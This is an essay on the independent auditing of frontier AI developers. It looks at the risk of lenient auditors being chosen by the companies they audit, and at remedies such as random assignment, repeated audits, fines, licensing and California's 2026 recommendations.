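None of these checks works well if developers can always find a lenient auditor and the checks come too late to matter. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If the agency's analyst didn't think the bundle deserved the top rating, AAA, the bank went to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but this didn't help much. A strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened to close a firm.

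This is an opinion piece, but the history is well known and the parallel is close. It also shows that agreement between raters can be weak evidence of accuracy. Credit agencies agree closely about companies, yet competition for the banks' business pushed their ratings of loan bundles in the same wrong direction.

AI evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assemblymember behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they "have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters.

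Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, a remedy that Anthropic has endorsed. Developers would no longer pay auditors directly, but the pressure that Saurous describes would remain, because an auditor also needs the developer's permission to come back. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to keep full editorial control and for companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. If two of those groups answered the same question, readers would also get a rare measure of how far evaluators agree.

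Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. These rules should reduce the most obvious conflicts, but an audit firm could comply with all of them and still be known as lenient.

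Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for them. Scholl fairly objects that it also "destroys the competitive incentives" that are supposed to make auditors improve their methods. But competition improves only what customers want to buy, and Scholl himself expects auditors who compete for developers to offer the minimum that the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible. If he is right, random assignment would lose little. A regulator could also restore some competition by giving more audits to firms whose results are confirmed when someone repeats their work.

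A weaker reform is to let the developer choose its own auditor while the regulator picks the second team at random. If the chosen auditors regularly give higher scores than the assigned teams, developers are probably choosing lenient firms, but it could take a long time to find out. Suppose two audits of the same developer typically differ by 8 points for reasons unrelated to average severity, and the regulator repeats one audit a year. After ten years, its estimate of the average gap would have a margin of error of about ±6 points, about as large as the bias in the earlier example, in which every developer hired the most lenient of five firms. Repeating three audits a year would narrow the ten-year margin to about ±3 points.

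### An auditor of auditors

Someone has to choose the sample, pay for the second team and decide what happens to an auditor who did poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would have the final say over its standards, to give the body legitimacy, but the body would be outside government so that it could keep up with the industry. It could hold auditors to account through measures such as revoking their accreditation. Until such a body exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of audit quality and publish the results.

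As in financial auditing, an overseer could check whether an AI auditor interviewed the people it claims to have interviewed, kept its records and explained its departures from the rubric. Judging whether it gave the right grade would be much harder, because AI safety has no equivalent of accounting principles. A new overseer would have to develop some criteria through its own decisions, so it should publish those decisions, as Hill recommends for bank appeals.

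The overseer would also need penalties large enough to deter leniency. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Suppose leniency earns an audit firm an extra $200,000 in profit, and the overseer repeats one audit in six. Even if a repeated audit always exposed the leniency, a fine that size would cost the firm only about $124,000 on average, so leniency would still be profitable. The fine would have to be more than $1.2 million, or the overseer would have to repeat more than one audit in four.

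Losing its licence would be a far heavier penalty for a firm than this, but regulators may be reluctant to impose it. According to Scholl, governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. AI auditing could have the same problem from the start. If only five firms can audit a frontier developer and the state suspends one, its clients may struggle to find a replacement in time for the yearly audit that Illinois requires. If firms know that regulators won't revoke a licence, the threat will not deter them much. Smaller penalties might work better, such as making the firm repeat the audit at its own expense or barring it from taking new clients for a year.

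### California's November recommendations

In November 2026, California proposed to take on parts of the overseer's job. The state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations after consulting outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state rather than the companies should set baseline standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during a model's training and development and after its release.

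This goes further than the September executive order, which contemplated standards that an IVO had judged adequate. With a state baseline, every auditor would have to apply the same minimum, and departures could affect only requirements above it. If the baseline listed the topics that every audit must cover, it would remove much of the disagreement over scope. The report covers only catastrophic risk, so audits of other harms, such as discrimination, could vary as much as before.

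According to CalMatters, the recommendations would also have the state license auditors and let it revoke the licence of one that fails to maintain sufficient independence or technical expertise. Neither ground clearly covers an expert, independent firm that departs from the rubric for bad reasons. SB 813 already mentions failure to follow appropriate standards as a possible ground for suspension, and a new law would need a similar provision. Revocation is also a poor response to a single bad score. The report recommends letting the state order companies to correct problems, according to Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project. Legislators could also let the state order auditors to correct their audit reports.

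The report recommends only that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them. In comments collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who pays auditors and who selects them, which he called an encouraging sign. Leaving this open may be good politics, but the rest of the scheme depends on these choices because they decide whether a lenient auditor gains or loses clients.

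One recommendation, a state surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, could make matters slightly worse. The money would fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, but the surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to the price of a quick one. A flat charge on each large developer could raise the same money without this effect.

The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes part of the report's aim as ensuring that auditors carry out accurate risk assessments and "not just regulatory theater". Licensing can keep out people who lack the skills, but it doesn't show whether a licensed auditor's assessments are accurate. To check accuracy, the state would need to repeat some audits or compare past conclusions with later incidents.

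Much of the praise for the report comes from people with a stake in the idea. Andrew Freedman, who called it a "full-throated endorsement" of IVOs, runs Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Hadfield, one of the four experts, had earlier proposed a similar system with Jack Clark of Anthropic. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit where Miles Brundage works, welcomed the combination of government minimum standards and independent verification. Their support is weak evidence that the recommendations would work, though it doesn't count against them.

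### Too few people to review

Reviewers must understand both the rubric and the technology, and the audits will already employ many of the people who do. Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warn that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. They also want audits to examine a company's internal incentives, which requires another kind of expert. Adding a second reviewer for every part of every audit could nearly double the demand for these experts.

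This is a strong objection to repeating all audits and a weaker one to reviewing departures. In the 72-to-65 example, the second reviewer has to understand manipulation and the rubric, but not data centre security. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialties, and suggest that auditors fill gaps through subcontracting and consortia. An overseer could use the same endorsements to find a reviewer for one departure, but would then have to check that the reviewer doesn't work for a rival of the auditor or hope to be hired by the developer.

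The shortage also affects the standard of review, because fresh review by someone who knows less than the auditor could easily replace a good judgement with a worse one. Such a reviewer can still check whether the auditor opened the monitoring records, or whether the weights add up to 100%. As the overseer hires more expert reviewers, it could review grades more closely.

AI tools could do some of the review, since checking that each grade has the required evidence is fairly mechanical. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible and make them reproducible. But if the auditor and reviewer use the same model, they may miss the same problems, so the overseer should require different tools for at least part of the review.

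### A rubric that can still change

The first rubrics for AI audits will probably be poor, and strict review could keep them in use too long. Auditors who see reviewers overturn unusual departures will stop making them, including the ones that would have exposed a gap in the rubric. After a few years, the scores might look consistent even though every auditor ignored the same new danger.

Legal force may add to the problem. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Assessors can also find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, however, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent the opposite failure, in which a company tests its models just to reassure the public. Both views are plausible. A state could require the audit and a short list of topics by law,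 and keep the grade descriptions and weights in a document that is easier to revise.

Some researchers have proposed an AI Audit Standards Board that would write audit standards and update them as the technology changes. The board would need to learn from departures. For example, if four of six auditors added a criterion for manipulation in the same year, the board should probably add one to the rubric. If a reviewer overturned three attempts by auditors to replace a test they considered outdated, the board should ask whether the test or the auditors were at fault.

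When the board adds a criterion, it could ask auditors to report scores under both the old and new rubrics for the first year. Readers would then know how much of a change in scores came from the rubric. With only one score, they would face the same confusion as with the transparency index's rewritten indicators.

### What the evidence favours

Moderate evidence supports having a second auditor score the audit evidence separately before the report is published, discuss any differences with the first auditor, and keep a record of both sets of scores. It comes mainly from the King County trial, which made reluctant inspectors more willing to cite violations. The same effect would be useful in AI auditing, where auditors have reasons to be lenient. However, the trial covered only one food inspection programme, and its effect on consistency was uncertain.

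There is less direct evidence for published reasons than for the other checks. Federal judges had to explain their departures after *Booker*, but their departure rates still grew further apart, so reasons alone are unlikely to make auditors consistent. A regulator should still require them, because they take little effort to write and the other checks depend heavily on them.

The case for repeating a random sample of audits rests mostly on logic. Of the five arrangements, only this one both checks for lenient scores without waiting for a complaint and collects new evidence. Sentencing research suggests that people depart from guidelines in more similar ways when they expect a strict review, but it can't show how often audits would need to be repeated to have that effect on auditors. A regulator could start with one or two audits a year, having a second team repeat the work on every criterion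 where the first team departed from the rubric and on a few others chosen at random. It could do more if the two teams often disagreed.

The evidence is clearest about appeals. Developers should be able to appeal, because some auditors will make unfair mistakes, and a short period for correcting factual errors before publication would settle many disputes with little effort. But banks have had a right of appeal for three decades, and they have no reason to contest a rating that is too generous. An AI regulator that relied on appeals alone would therefore never hear about an auditor who raised a 65 to a 72.
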